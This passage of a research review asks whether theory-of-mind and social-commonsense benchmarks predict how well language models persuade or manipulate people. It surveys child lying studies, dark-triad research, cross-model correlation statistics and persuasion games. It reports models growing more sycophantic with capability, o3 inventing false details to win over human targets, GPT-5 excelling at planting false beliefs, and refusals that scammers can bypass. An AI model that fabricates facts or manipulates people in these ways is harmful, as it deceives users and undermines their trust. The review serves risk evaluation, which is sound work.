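The game required very little of the liar, though. The experimenter believed everything, so the children did not have to sound convincing or remember a cover story. They already had a reason to lie because they wanted the prize. The training seems to have taught them that someone else could be wrong about where the candy was, an idea today's models hardly need to learn.

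Training can also affect older children. In *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked with 66 children aged 9 and 10 who had been honest about a disappointing present. Half spent four weekly sessions discussing stories about misunderstandings, persuasion and bluffs. Two weeks later, they were more likely than the control group to tell a kind lie about the present, but the effect had disappeared after six months. The sessions also covered what a character could say to change another's mind, so they taught planning as well as inference. One student teacher led the trained group and another led the control group, so the teachers may account for part of the difference.

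Studies that follow children over time give mixed results. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, tested 104 children three times, four months apart. Earlier understanding of false beliefs predicted later lying after the researchers allowed for age, verbal ability and self-control, which is close to incremental validity. Earlier lying did not predict later understanding. However, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, used a similar design with 97 slightly younger children and found that understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying. Simpler abilities, such as knowing that people want different things, did predict it. Talwar and colleagues tested children at four and again at six and found no link at all.

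### Able but unwilling

Children who understand other people better may use that understanding to be kind. Lee and Imuta found that theory of mind is linked about as strongly to lies that help others as to selfish ones. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (2023), children aged 3 to 5 who understood false beliefs better told more lies to win something for another person.

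Some high scorers are also more honest. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* discusses work by O'Connor and Evans, who found that preschoolers with better theory of mind were less likely to cheat in a guessing game. *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence* describes a study in which young adolescents with better theory of mind tended to tell only occasional lies, mostly kind ones. Children with better theory of mind are also better at keeping a lie going, so a lack of skill can't explain their honesty.

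Adults differ just as much in their willingness to lie. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* notes in its review of the research that some tell the truth whatever they stand to gain, and others lie whatever happens. Members of both groups could get the same score on a theory of mind test.

In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (2011), Stéphane Côté and colleagues measured how much people knew about managing emotions. The link between a manipulative personality and mistreating others was stronger among those who knew more. In a separate experiment, the same knowledge strengthened the link between caring about being moral and acting generously. These results suggest that emotional skill helps people do what they were already inclined to do, so a high score is worrying only in someone with bad intentions.

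### Manipulative adults

Machiavellianism is a personality trait marked by cynicism, calculation and a readiness to deceive and exploit people. Psychologists usually measure it with questionnaires, and often study it with narcissism and psychopathy as the "dark triad". If manipulation required an unusual talent for reading people, we would expect highly Machiavellian people to have it.

Manipulative people don't report having the social understanding that such tests measure. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) combined 14 studies of 5,328 people and separated cognitive empathy (understanding what others think and feel) from affective empathy (sharing their feelings).

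| Trait | Correlation with understanding others | Correlation with sharing their feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Narcissism | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.13 |

The −0.09 for Machiavellianism corresponds to less than 1% of the variation. Highly Machiavellian people therefore say that they understand others about as well as most people do, but that they feel noticeably less for them. These are questionnaire answers, though, and Shukla and Upadhyay warn that self-reported empathy reflects the motivation to empathise more than the skill. They also cite evidence that Machiavellians use cognitive empathy when it serves their goals. For example, a man who takes no interest in his colleagues' feelings might read them very well during a pay negotiation.

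Tests with right and wrong answers avoid this problem. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 such studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse. The result held in an analysis limited to tasks that require working out another person's mental state and telling it apart from one's own. The deficit was larger for the interpersonal and emotional traits, which include manipulativeness and pathological lying, than for impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. These results give no sign that people with psychopathic traits are unusually good at working out what others think or feel, though callous people may make less effort on a test when they have nothing to gain.

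Some findings point the other way. *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind-reading ability. One result was particularly surprising* (Dolan, 2025) reports a study in which adults who described themselves as more callous did better on a test of reading other people's minds. *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* reviews a study by Wai and Tiliopoulos in which narcissism had a small positive correlation with cognitive empathy (0.18), while the correlation for Machiavellianism was again near zero (−0.08). The review's interpretation is that people with dark traits keep the ability to read emotions and use it for their own ends. This is compatible with the weak correlations, since someone with an ordinary understanding of people can use it to do a great deal of harm.

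All of this research has a serious gap. A Machiavellianism questionnaire measures how inclined people are to manipulate, not how well they do it, so a clumsy manipulator and a skilled one could get the same score. Success at work is a poor substitute for a measure of that skill, but O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*, found that Machiavellianism and psychopathy were associated with worse job performance across 245 samples. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* found almost no studies relating the Dark Triad traits to social intelligence, so evidence on broader social skill is also thin.

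The adult studies therefore provide more information about people's propensity to manipulate than about their capability. They are good evidence that a high score on a social test does not indicate that someone is a manipulator. They do not establish whether, of two people equally determined to deceive someone, the one with the higher score would be more successful.

### From people to models

Even a strong correlation in people might not hold for language models. Grip strength helps predict how well an elderly person can climb stairs because both depend on overall muscle condition. A steel clamp grips harder than any person but can't climb stairs, because nothing in it links the two abilities. Anyone applying a human test to a language model would have to check that the abilities linked in people are also linked in the model.

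A test of social understanding relies on similar ties. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, distinguish two ways of passing one. "Associative" theory of mind is a set of learned links between cues and behaviour, such as the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. "Causal" theory of mind is an understanding of how beliefs and desires produce behaviour, which also lets someone consider what would happen if a belief or desire changed. Either kind gives the right answer about where Sally will look for her marble, but only the causal kind helps someone plan a remark that will change her mind.

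A child who passes has probably learned some of both, since children often try to get things from people and see what works. Adults evidently have the causal kind too, because the human players in Moore's persuasion game did moderately well even when they had to find out for themselves what the other side knew and wanted. A model may have learned to answer questions about characters mostly from text about characters. If so, its score would be weaker evidence about persuasion than the same score from a person, and the same caution would apply to its high scores on emotional intelligence tests.

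People's abilities also develop together for reasons that do not apply to models. Children get better at language, self-control and theory of mind as they grow, and all three help with lying. They want sweets and fear being told off, so they soon use a new ability to deceive. But refusal training can stop a model from using a deceptive skill it has. And much of the human evidence comes from children who are only just beginning to pass false-belief tasks, so we can learn little from it about differences between models that pass nearly all of them.

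One reply is that models learn from text written by people, which may recreate many of the human ties between reading people and influencing them. Novels describe a seducer noticing a widow's loneliness and then show what he says to her. Sales manuals explain what customers worry about and how to answer them. A model that learns to predict such text has to learn something about both skills, often from the same page, so it could pick up the connection without having any desires.

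This makes some link plausible, but its strength is hard to guess. Plenty of persuasive writing, such as advertisements and election leaflets, isn't aimed at anyone in particular, so a model can learn to persuade from it without learning to read an individual. Learning from the same text also ties a model's social understanding to almost everything else it learns, including chemistry and chess, so a correlation between social understanding and persuasion could reflect only general capability.

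A training experiment on models could settle this. Ding's design suggests comparing the trained model with a second copy trained on an unrelated skill. Both copies would then try to persuade people who, unlike the experimenter in Ding's study of three-year-olds, should be free to disbelieve them.

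## Comparisons of scores across many models

Most researchers who want to know what a benchmark predicts take already trained models, score each on the benchmark and on another task, and check whether the two sets of scores rank the models in a similar order. They usually measure this with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which works like r but compares the models' ranks instead of their exact scores. Each model is one data point, as each child was in the studies of lying.

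Ranking many models on both a social commonsense benchmark and another task directly tests the benchmark's criterion validity, and it takes little work when the other task is also a text test. But the two rankings can agree just because generally capable models do better on both.

### Commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks

Gevers and Daelemans compared 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from six families (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Pythia and OPT). They tested each model on four commonsense benchmarks: SocialIQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande (what an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to) and Physical IQA (knowledge of ordinary objects). They also used a reworked version of each benchmark and three control tests covering grammar, graduate-level science, and mathematics with logic.

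The researchers then checked how well the commonsense scores predicted performance on eight other tasks. They made dozens of comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance, so they corrected for how many they made.

| Task | What it tests | Questions | Positive correlations after correction | Prediction for a new family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a mistaken character believes | 192 | Yes | Good (R² = 0.48) |
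| TRIP | How actions change physical objects | 100 | Yes | Good (R² = 0.45) |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | No | Modest (R² = 0.24) |
| SARC7 | Which kind of sarcasm a remark contains | 100 | Yes, on accuracy | Failed |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No | Failed |
| Implicature | What a speaker hints at | 121 | No, and some negative | Mixed |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a veiled request | 64 | No | Mixed |
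| TimeDial | When events in a conversation happen | 60 | No | Mixed |

For the last column, Gevers and Daelemans fitted a statistical model to five families and used it to predict the scores of the sixth. R² is the share of the variation that the prediction explains, and it falls below zero when the prediction is worse than guessing the average. It was below zero in every attempt to predict scores on the emotion and sarcasm tasks, even though accuracy on the sarcasm task correlated with the benchmarks. That correlation may have come from differences between particular families, which would not help predict the scores of a new one.

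False Beliefs is a theory of mind task, so the success in predicting it is encouraging for social tests. But the predictions used the average of all four commonsense benchmarks, so they don't show that SocialIQA contributed anything the other three didn't. The failure on emotions is also inconclusive, because that test has only 31 questions and one lucky guess raises a model's score by about three points.

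Overall, benchmarks correlated less well with tasks in their own area than with tasks in other areas. SocialIQA had an average correlation of 0.28 with the eight tasks, below Physical IQA's 0.38, and the control test of mathematics and logic was a notable predictor of False Beliefs. This is probably because the four original benchmarks ranked the models in nearly the same order. Their average correlation with one another works out at about 0.92, so a model that ranks high on SocialIQA usually ranks high on Physical IQA too.

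Choosing a model for one of the other tasks by its SocialIQA score would have worked little better than choosing at random. A model's rank on SocialIQA differed from its rank on the other task by 6.3 places on average, compared with about 7.7 if the 23 models were shuffled at random. Typically, about one of the top three models on SocialIQA was also in the top three on the other task.

One of the strongest correlations also weakened sharply when the benchmark was paraphrased. Across 23 models, WinoGrande correlated with False Beliefs at 0.88, but its paraphrased version correlated at only 0.35. Paraphrasing should not have changed the ability being tested, but it may have added noise, or the original correlation may have depended partly on quirks of wording.

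### Allowing for general capability

Partial correlation is a standard way to test for incremental validity. Call the benchmark b, the outcome o and general capability g. The formula is

r(b,o given g) = [r(b,o) − r(b,g) × r(o,g)] / √([1 − r(b,g)²] × [1 − r(o,g)²])

The numerator is the observed correlation minus the part that general capability would produce by itself. Dividing by the denominator rescales the result to the variation that general capability does not explain.

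Suppose a social benchmark correlates with influence on people at 0.70, while general capability correlates with the benchmark at 0.85 and with influence at 0.80. General capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 between the benchmark and influence. The partial correlation, which controls for general capability, is (0.70 − 0.68) / √((1 − 0.85²)(1 − 0.80²)), or about 0.06, so the benchmark adds practically nothing to general capability as a predictor of influence.

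The result is very sensitive to small errors. If the observed correlation were 0.80 instead of 0.70, the partial correlation would be 0.38, and a developer might reasonably want to run the test. With 23 models, chance alone can easily move a correlation by 0.10.

When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and the three control tests, no partial correlation remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is only weak evidence against incremental validity, because so many controls leave little information in 23 data points. By a rough calculation, a partial correlation would have needed to reach about 0.5 to be significant even before the correction. Some estimates remained large, especially the partial correlation between HellaSwag and TRIP.

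Their predictions for new families look more favourable, because adding the commonsense scores improved R² for False Beliefs by 0.77. But model size and the control tests alone gave an R² of about −0.28, so they can hardly have captured general capability. The smallest models have only a billion parameters and were probably close to guessing on graduate-level science. The commonsense benchmarks are easier, so they may just have measured the general capability of weak models better than the controls did.

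### How much of a benchmark score is general

A single factor explains most of the differences between models on standard benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor accounted for 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. A strong general factor doesn't rule out separate abilities, however. In the 19-model analysis, a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test correlated at only 0.04, although that figure may be based on as few as five models.

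The factor may not be an ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors largely stand in for model size. Human test scores don't have this problem, because people can't be scaled up as models can. When Kearns accounted for size separately in the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and more specific capabilities became visible. Separating out size might also make a social ability easier to find, although Kearns did not look for one that predicts influence.

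The same overlap affects tests that developers present as evidence of safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested 26 chat models on twelve general benchmarks and used the main factor in the results, which explained about 71% of the variation, as a capability score. They then correlated this score with the models' results on safety tests, scored so that higher meant safer. The benchmarks used for the capability score included WinoGrande, HellaSwag and Physical IQA, three of the four commonsense benchmarks that Gevers and Daelemans studied.

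Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability. The correlation was −0.67 for sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The correlation was −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records power-seeking and harmful behaviour. Ren and colleagues suggest that knowledge of ethics rises with capability while ethical behaviour need not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability.

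These results matter for manipulation because sycophancy influences people in a way users rarely request. If Ren and colleagues had included a social benchmark that tracked capability, higher scores on it would probably have correlated with more sycophancy across those 26 models. A regulator could have mistaken this for evidence that understanding people makes a model flatter them, when both might have increased with model size. The correlation could also reverse in a later generation of models if developers trained against flattery, even if the social test still measured the same thing.

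### Real links that a comparison can miss

A weak correlation can also be misleading. Suppose a test of French predicts well how people cope with living in France when the group runs from beginners to native speakers. Among native speakers alone, it may predict almost nothing, because they all score near the top. Statisticians call this range restriction. If u is the spread of scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the full group, the expected correlation in the narrow group is

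r(narrow) = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If the correlation is 0.70 in the full group and the narrow group has a quarter of the spread, the formula gives a correlation of 0.24 in the narrow group. The SocialIQA scores of today's strongest models have been similarly close together for years. The correlation would also be weak if better understanding stopped helping above some threshold. Only a harder test that spreads out the strong models' scores can distinguish between these two explanations.

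Unreliable measurement has a similar effect. Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, for instance with one half of the questions and then the other. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the benchmark × reliability of the outcome)

If the true correlation is 0.60 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.80, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.38. A social benchmark with ambiguous questions, or an experiment with few participants per model, could therefore hide a useful link. An unreliable measure of general capability causes the opposite error. Controlling for it removes too little of the shared variation, so some of the effect of general capability is wrongly attributed to the social benchmark.

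The scoring method can also create a false link between test scores. Gevers and Daelemans scored every task by the probability a model gave each answer. Chizhov and colleagues found that this method favours longer answers on HellaSwag. The smallest Llama 3.2 model got 72% of questions right when the correct answer was the longest, and 59% otherwise. If this bias is stronger in some models than in others, it could raise or lower a model's scores on several tests together. Experiments on people avoid this problem because a participant's change of opinion doesn't depend on the probability a model gave an answer.

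### Evidence for shared social abilities

The best evidence that social tests measure something in common is that models that score higher on theory of mind also tend to score higher on pragmatics, the understanding of what speakers mean beyond their literal words (someone who says "It's cold in here" may want a window closed). In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) gave 48 open models 22 sets of theory of mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Average scores on the two correlated at 0.68 across models.

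Theory of mind scores also predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language benchmarks did, after controlling for model size and fine-tuning. This looks like incremental validity, but neither benchmark is a good measure of general reasoning. One tests grammar, and the other tests whether one sentence follows from another. General reasoning might help a model both track beliefs and understand hints, so it could explain the result.

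Tsvilodub and colleagues also intervened inside 20 of the models. In each one, they selected the internal units that responded most differently to stories about minds than to matched stories without mental states, at most 1% of the total, and switched them off. Accuracy fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics tests, and it fell more than when they switched off the same number of units that showed no such difference. The models therefore seem to rely partly on the same units for both kinds of test.

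That machinery may not be specifically social. Switching off the units had a similar effect on an object-tracking task, which suggests that the tests share a partial dependence on remembering who or what is where. Pragmatics scores also didn't fall reliably more than scores on the language benchmarks. The work gives some support for a social ability, but none of the tasks measured planning what to say.

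### When the outcome is persuasion

Replacing the text tasks with persuasion tests raises a new problem, because different persuasion tests rank the same models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compares nine automated tests on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6-Sol. Most of the tests used another language model as the target. The average correlation between the eight reliable tests was only 0.25, and seven different models came first on at least one of the nine. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

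This limits how well any social benchmark could predict persuasion scores. If eight persuasion tests correlate with each other at 0.25 on average, no single score can correlate with them above about 0.59 on average. Even a perfect measure of social understanding would miss much of what makes a model succeed on one persuasion test and fail on another.

Refusals account for part of the disagreement. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero persuasion, and models that refused some tasks but not others lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. They also applied the capability check from Ren and colleagues. Most tests of rational persuasion, where a model argues openly, tracked general capability, but two of the three manipulation tests did not. More capable models often refused the manipulative tasks. A social benchmark that mainly tracks capability would therefore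 predict rational persuasion reasonably well and manipulation badly, at least while refusals count as failures. This would offer little reassurance about a model whose refusals a scammer had bypassed.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) offers little support for a specifically social test. Ten models tried to persuade simulated clients, and their success correlated at 0.77 with how much they adapted to the client and at 0.75 with their general dialogue quality. With only ten models, that difference is too small to be meaningful. Both ratings also came from the persuasive conversations, whereas a developer would want to know the social score before the persuasion began.

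*PerSo* (2026), by Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, tested models on 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit any reply that changes it. The models had to predict what the poster would believe, feel and intend after reading a reply, and to pick which of two replies had actually changed the poster's mind. Scores on both tasks generally rose with model size. The best model slightly beat the best of three human participants at picking the persuasive reply, but the best human was better at predicting mental states.

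The two tasks use the same conversations, so PerSo is well suited to testing whether models that are better at reading people are also better at recognising what persuades them. But recognising a persuasive reply is easier than writing one, so a model that can recognise them may not be able to write them. The winning replies were also 56% longer on average, so a model could get some of the answers right by choosing the longer reply.

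An experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) comes closest to comparing social commonsense scores with persuasion across models. In it, 8,913 people discussed topics such as nuclear energy with models that tried to change their opinions. The success rate ranged from 41% to 63% across the nine models with published results, and models with greater general capability tended to do better. The 2026 edition describes the correlation as strong. The 2025 report names empathy as one of the skills that persuasion needs and lists a dataset for testing it, but it compares persuasion with an average of scores for reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following.

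### The missing study

No published study appears to have correlated models' social benchmark scores with their measured influence on people. Adding social scores to an existing experiment would be easy, but with nine models a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, even before controlling for general capability. Combining separate experiments has not helped much so far. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistently significant effect of model choice, probably because there were too few studies to detect one.

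A proper study would need many more models, about 48 for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4. At the 2025 experiment's rate of roughly 900 participants per model, that means more than 40,000 people, which may explain why nobody has run one. Using fewer people per model would save money but make each model's measured influence less reliable, which would shrink the observed correlation.

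Testing a wide range of models, from weak to strong, makes a correlation easier to find but lets general capability account for much of it. The study should include groups of models with similar general capability and different social scores, especially among the strongest models. Every model would take a broad set of general benchmarks and a hard social test with new, private questions. Researchers would then randomly assign people to models, keep the topics and instructions the same, and include a comparison group that talks to a model about something unrelated. They would measure people's behavior as well as their stated beliefs, and report models' refusals separately from failed attempts.

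Comparing a single model before and after improving its social understanding would avoid some of these difficulties. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied several techniques that raise theory of mind scores to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Some were prompts, such as an instruction to take the other person's perspective, and others involved further training. The altered versions of GPT-4o got better ratings in simulated counselling. But 100 people who talked to the models about problems such as a job crisis and ranked their replies showed no significant preference for the altered versions.

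That result counts against the idea that a higher score makes a noticeable difference in conversation. It is weaker evidence about manipulation, because a manipulative reply may work best when the person notices nothing special about it. Also, people ranked the replies by how much they liked them, and nobody measured whether the replies changed what they believed or did.

Researchers could also check what a model expects before it speaks. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for experiments in which a system predicts how a real person will respond to a particular move, the researchers or the system choose that move, and the researchers compare the prediction with the response. None of the 25 language-model papers they checked contained one. They propose a negotiation in which the model forecasts the person's reaction to each of two messages, one conceding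 an item and the other repeating the offer with a reason. A coin toss then decides which message the person receives. The model shows insight only if its forecast beats both a prediction based only on the conversation so far and one based only on how often people accept each message.

Adding such forecasts to a persuasion experiment would show whether the models that predict people best also persuade them most. They might not. Jiang and Wang cite a 2014 study of educational games by Mandel and colleagues, in which better predictions of learners' responses led to a less effective teaching strategy.

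## Persuasion games that require working out what the target knows and wants

A persuader who can predict how people will react still needs the facts those predictions depend on. A car salesman, for example, needs to find out whether a customer has children before he can judge whether a bigger boot will appeal to them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) presents MindGames, a persuasion game that requires planning theory of mind. To win reliably, a player has to find out what the other player knows and wants, then use the answers to decide what to say.

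### How the game works

Two players discuss three policy proposals on a subject such as AI, ocean energy or school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. In the AI scenario, the attributes are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target doesn't know four of the facts. It likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each attribute, and it picks the proposal that best fits those preferences, given what it knows so far.

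In the example from Moore and colleagues' 2026 paper, the persuader wants proposal A, and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes fast development but doesn't know that A would speed up development, so revealing this adds a point to A. Revealing that C would reduce safety and control takes a point from C, and the target switches to A. But B would also speed up development, and it would increase public trust, which the target likes too. If the persuader reveals these facts as well, B gains two points and the target chooses B.

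Every game has this structure, so a persuader who says nothing loses, and so does one who says everything. Praising only the preferred proposal doesn't work either. Of the nine facts, the persuader needs two, must avoid two others, and can mention the remaining five without harm. A player who names n facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins with probability

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

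The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then naming both useful ones. The result peaks at only 7.5%, when n = 6.

In "revealed" games, the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and one well-chosen message is enough to win. In "hidden" games, the persuader has to ask the target for this information.

The target in the 2025 study was a simple program that answered direct questions truthfully but never volunteered information. It accepted every fact it was given and ignored rhetoric. When two proposals tied, it stayed with the one it had initially preferred.

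### o1-preview rarely asked

The 2025 study compared 124 people with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. People won 29% of hidden games. o1-preview won 11 percentage points fewer, and its win rate was not significantly above 10%, the researchers' generous allowance for luck. The paper reports inconsistent figures for this rate, ranging from 10% to 20%. In revealed games, o1-preview won 78% and people won 22%.

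o1-preview had done better than GPT-5 on SimpleToM's behaviour questions, but it did badly when it had to find out for itself what the target didn't know.

The models often didn't ask enough about the target. People asked about everything the target knew and liked in about 40% of games, while the models did so in 0–23%, depending on the model. o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts in its first message to the target, compared with 0.5 for people. A persuader can't take a fact back, so a careless first message can lose the game immediately. People won more often as the conversation went on, but the models did no better with eight messages than with one.

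Moore and colleagues then changed the hidden game in several ways and had models play 20 games of each version. Hinting that the persuader might want to ask about preferences didn't help. Showing o1-preview a complete winning game raised its success rate to 60%. Requiring it to choose explicitly, at every turn, between asking and disclosing raised the rate to 80%, about the same as in revealed games. With only 20 games, the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%, but even 56% is far above the model's usual result.

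o1-preview could therefore use the answers once it had them, and its main problem was that it didn't ask. Weaker models such as GPT-4o had a different problem, since they asked more questions in the changed versions and still didn't win more often. As with the reminders on SimpleToM, a developer could build the choice between asking and disclosing into an agent.

### o3 against the program and against people

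The 2026 study tested a later OpenAI model, o3, in three experiments. The first used the same program as a target and reused the human results from 2025. In the second, the researchers told human targets which attributes to like and dislike, and paid them a dollar whenever they chose the best proposal by those values. In the third, the targets followed their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. Participants learned only afterwards whether they had been talking to a person or to o3.

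| Target | Condition | o3 won | People won | Games (o3, people) | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% | About 200 each | Yes |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% | About 200 each | Yes |
| People in a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43, 44 | No |
| People in a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 35, 62 | Yes |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23, 57 | No |
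| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 18, 48 | Borderline |

The 94% is 17 wins in 18 games. The difference from people's 54% has a p-value of 0.013, which rises to 0.051 after correction for the number of hypotheses tested, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. When the analysis includes games that the researchers had excluded, this difference is clearly significant, and o3's lead in the hidden games with people's own values also becomes significant.

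Moore and colleagues counted how many questions each persuader asked about the target's knowledge or preferences, and how many facts it disclosed. These are the averages for hidden games:

| Target | o3: questions | o3: facts | People: questions | People: facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People in a role | 0.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own values | 0.6 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

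Against the program, o3 did ask questions, but often too late. In one game that it lost, it began by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust, and only later learned that the program disliked both. It then argued that A's effect on safety was "massive", which the program ignored because the game has no effect sizes. In a game that a human won, the persuader first asked what the program disliked, learned that its dislikes included economic competitiveness, and pointed out that C would increase it while A would reduce it.

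With human targets, o3 almost stopped asking and still persuaded about half of them.

### Why people were easier to persuade

The researchers checked whether the facts alone explained these wins by working out what the program would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each human target. In the hidden role-play games, o3 persuaded 51% of people and would have persuaded the program in 2% of games. Human persuaders persuaded 34% of people and would also have persuaded the program in 2% of games. In games where people followed their own values, o3 persuaded 66% of people across both conditions and would have persuaded the program in 12% of games.

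The role-play results don't support the conclusion that the targets were gullible. People made the same choice as the program in 61% of games, a different but equally good choice in 20%, and a better choice in 19%. They almost never made a worse one. Part of the difference comes from how the program handles ties. It always stays with its first preference, which puts the persuader at a disadvantage, whereas a person may agree to switch to an equally good option. In some games, the persuader's proposal was also better for the target than the target's original one.

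The role-play experiment is good evidence about persuasion but weak evidence about manipulation, because the targets lost nothing by giving in. The experiment with people's own values is harder to interpret, because a persuader could also win by changing what the target cared about.

Some of o3's methods are more worrying. The game specifies only whether a proposal raises or lowers something, but o3 invented details. It told one person that reefs around a proposal's turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20% and that a 2% royalty would go to the town budget, and it told another that school dietitians had helped draft a lunch plan. These inventions may account for some of o3's success, and they require very little knowledge of the person hearing them. o3's lead in the role-play games doesn't seem to come from writing more, since it remained after the researchers controlled for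 message length and the number of facts.

### Do persuasion and planning theory of mind come apart?

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion doesn't require planning theory of mind, since o3 showed no sign of it against the program and still persuaded people at least as well as other people did. The results support a narrower claim, that persuading someone in this game doesn't require it. Human persuaders apparently didn't use it much either. As a group they had shown the ability against the program, but with human targets they asked few questions, and their arguments would hardly ever have persuaded the program.

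Planning theory of mind may still help in persuasion, since the study compares only one model with one group of people. Testing whether it helps would require many persuaders who have the ability to different degrees. Moore and colleagues suggest having the same people play against both the program and human targets, then checking whether those who do well in one game do well in the other. One of their results suggests that knowing the target matters. With people's own values, o3's success rose from 43% in hidden games to 94% in revealed ones. That increase is uncertain, because it is no longer significant when the excluded games are included.

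The researchers dropped 182 of 413 role-play games and 224 of 422 games with people's own values because the target's opening choice didn't fit the target's values. Targets made this choice before reading any message, so the persuader can't have influenced it. But the rule removed 72–78% of o3's games in the last experiment, compared with 45–52% of the human persuaders' games. That left 41 games for o3, and each target could play up to five, so a few unusually agreeable people could have raised its score considerably.

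It is also unclear what o3's 6% win rate against the program shows. Winning a hidden game takes two skills: getting the target to say what it knows and wants, and working out which facts will change its choice. o3 was excellent at the second, winning three times as many revealed games as people did. It struggled with the first, but Moore and colleagues accept that the cause could be poor planning over several steps or trouble keeping track of information, rather than a lack of insight into minds. A persuader has to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information.

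The program also differs from people in that it volunteers nothing. A person who asks "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?" has revealed a preference without being asked for it. Models learn from conversations in which people help each other, so o3 may have been poorly prepared for a target like the program. This can't be the whole explanation for its success with people, however. If o3 had simply used what they volunteered to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the program too.

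Finally, the version of o3 in the study dates from April 2025. Its failure in hidden games is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, especially since a small change to the rules helped o1-preview.

### Bringing about beliefs by action

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) gives a more favourable picture of newer models. It reverses the usual false-belief story. The model gets a list of beliefs that characters should end up with, and has to bring them about by moving people and objects between rooms. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

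Six models attempted 600 tasks, some of which combined several goals or involved beliefs about other people's beliefs. Forty people, who had passed two practice tasks, also attempted the 600 tasks, with one person attempting each. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the people.

GPT-5's lead over people came from planting false beliefs. On the 160 tasks that involved only true beliefs, GPT-5 and people both succeeded nearly 90% of the time. In a summary on the website of Prolific, which recruited the participants, Slater and colleagues describe the greater difficulty of false beliefs as "a modest piece of reassurance". It offers little reassurance about GPT-5, whose success rate fell by only about 8 points on false beliefs, compared with about 35 points for people.

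The study is especially useful for judging benchmarks because every task also had a question-and-answer version. In that version, models read a story in which the same beliefs arose and answered questions about who believed what. The figures below are for the 440 tasks that included false beliefs.

| | Answered every question correctly | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
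| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| People | Not tested | 55% |

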